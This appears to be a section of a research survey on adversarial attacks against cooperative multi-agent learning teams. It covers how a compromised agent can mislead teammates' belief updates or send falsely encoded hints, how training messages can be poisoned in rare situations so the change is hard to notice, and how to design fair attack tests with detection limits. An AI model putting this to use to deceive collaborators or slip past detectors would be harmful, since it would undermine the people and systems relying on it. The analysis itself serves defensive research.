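### Signals that an attacker can imitate

An attacker that misleads teammates through a visible signal may not look bizarre at all, because the signal is an ordinary action. Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, a draft working paper, describe agents that infer each other's private information from their actions. In simplified form, an observer that sees action $u$ updates its belief in a private fact $f$ by

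$$P(f \mid u) = \frac{P(u \mid f)\,P(f)}{P(u)}$$

The update assumes that the other agent follows its usual policy, which gives $P(u \mid f)$. A compromised agent can break that assumption.

In the earlier braking example, a normal car drives on in 10% of cases when there is an obstacle and in 80% when there is none. If a compromised car sees an obstacle and drives on, the car behind it lowers its estimate of the danger from 10% to

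$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.8} \approx 1.4\%$$

The car drives on 73% of the time anyway, so this action alone gives a detector little evidence. It becomes suspicious only when the obstacle is discovered later.

A deliberate code gives the attacker more control. In the number-guessing game described earlier, an agent that sees a 7 and a 5 chooses a hint that encodes 2, the last digit of their sum. If it chooses a hint that encodes 3 instead, the agent with the 7 concludes that it has an 8, and the agent with the 5 concludes that it has a 6. The hint itself can still be true, because only the digit it encodes is false. A receiver can detect the false digit only if the hint happens to rule it out.

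Signalling through actions therefore carries some of the same risks as sending messages. An outsider can't forge a movement by radio, but it may be able to use a decoy vehicle or feed false data to a sensor. Digital signatures would have stopped an outsider from forging messages, but visible actions don't carry them.

### Messages that exist only during training

An attacker with access to the training process can change the messages that methods such as TACO and IWoL use as targets. The effect would remain in the networks after the channel is removed.

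IWoL's interaction decoder minimises a squared error, so if an attacker replaces message $m$ with $m'$ in a fraction $q$ of the training steps that share an observation, the best output for that observation becomes

$$(1-q)\,m + q\,m'$$

Replacing 5% of the messages moves the target by 5% of the difference. But if the attacker replaces every message that goes with an observation occurring in only 0.1% of steps, the target for that observation becomes $m'$, while the average error barely changes.

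A false target does not necessarily cause a harmful action. The same network also learns from reward, which penalizes bad decisions, and IWoL gives the message error a weight of only 0.05. TACO may be more exposed because its policy acts directly on the reconstructed messages. Neither method's published tests include poisoned messages, so the size of the risk is unknown.

Fujimoto and Pedersen attacked the training process, but in a different setting. They write that the methods they study do not presume explicit communication, yet their one experiment uses a trading game in which each of two players chooses from 12 utterances that the other observes. The players trained on belief probabilities between 0 and 1, which the attacker changed by up to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. After 1,000 episodes, nearly all the normal runs had reached the best policy, but far fewer of the attacked runs had.

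This experiment shows that corrupted beliefs can spoil training, but it provides little evidence about teams that don't send messages. A designer would also notice that the agents had not learned the task. Poisoning that changes the agents' behavior only in a rare situation would be harder to find.

An attacker who can reach only the team's radios cannot interfere with training in a closed simulator. Doing so requires access to the software, the training data or the computers. A team that trains on real vehicles, or on recordings from them, is also exposed to changes made in the field. Removing the message channel does not prevent attacks on rewards or on the simulated environment.

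### What a fair comparison needs

None of the attack studies described so far compares a communicating team with a silent one under equal conditions. In a partial comparison, Tu and colleagues found that an attacker without the victim's weights had a harder time attacking through messages than changing the victim's inputs directly, because it first had to match how the messages were encoded. Such an attacker may find a sensor easier to attack, if it can reach one.

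In Blumenkamp and Prorok's grid experiments, a selfish agent's messages did more harm than its movements, but the other agents still had their communication channel in both cases.

A fair test would use the following conditions.

- **Task:** Both teams face the same task with the same sensors and amount of training. The silent team uses the best available method for coordinating without messages.
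- **Attacker effort:** Both attackers have the same access to weights and sensors, control the same number of members and get the same number of practice episodes. The attacker of the communicating team may also use the channel, alone or together with false observations and actions.
- **Detection limit:** Each team has a detector that uses all the information available to it, set to raise a false alarm in the same share of normal episodes. An attack counts only if the detector misses it at least as often as a fixed rate.

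The detection limit replaces a limit on the size of changes, because adding 0.1 to a message is not comparable to adding 0.1 to a sensor reading. Standen and colleagues likewise treat causing harm and avoiding detection as an attacker's two goals.

A team that communicates can be attacked in more ways, but it could still perform better than a silent team. If someone feeds one car a false image of an empty road, a message from another car may correct the error. Without messages, the car has no second source of information unless it can infer the danger from its teammates' behaviour.

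The result would also change the break-even calculation for the channel, which assumed that an attacker leaves a team without messages unharmed. Let $G$ be the communicating team's advantage without an attack, and $H$ the silent team's advantage under attack. If $G$ and $H$ are both positive, the channel is worth having as long as the share of attacked episodes satisfies

$$p < \frac{G}{G+H}$$

In the earlier invented example, the communicating team succeeded 98% of the time normally and 40% under attack, while the silent team succeeded 75% of the time. This gave a limit of about 40%. If attacks reduce the silent team's success rate to 55%, then $G = 23$ and $H = 15$, and the limit rises to about 61%. If attacks reduce the silent team's rate to 40% or less, the communicating team does at least as well however often the attacker strikes.
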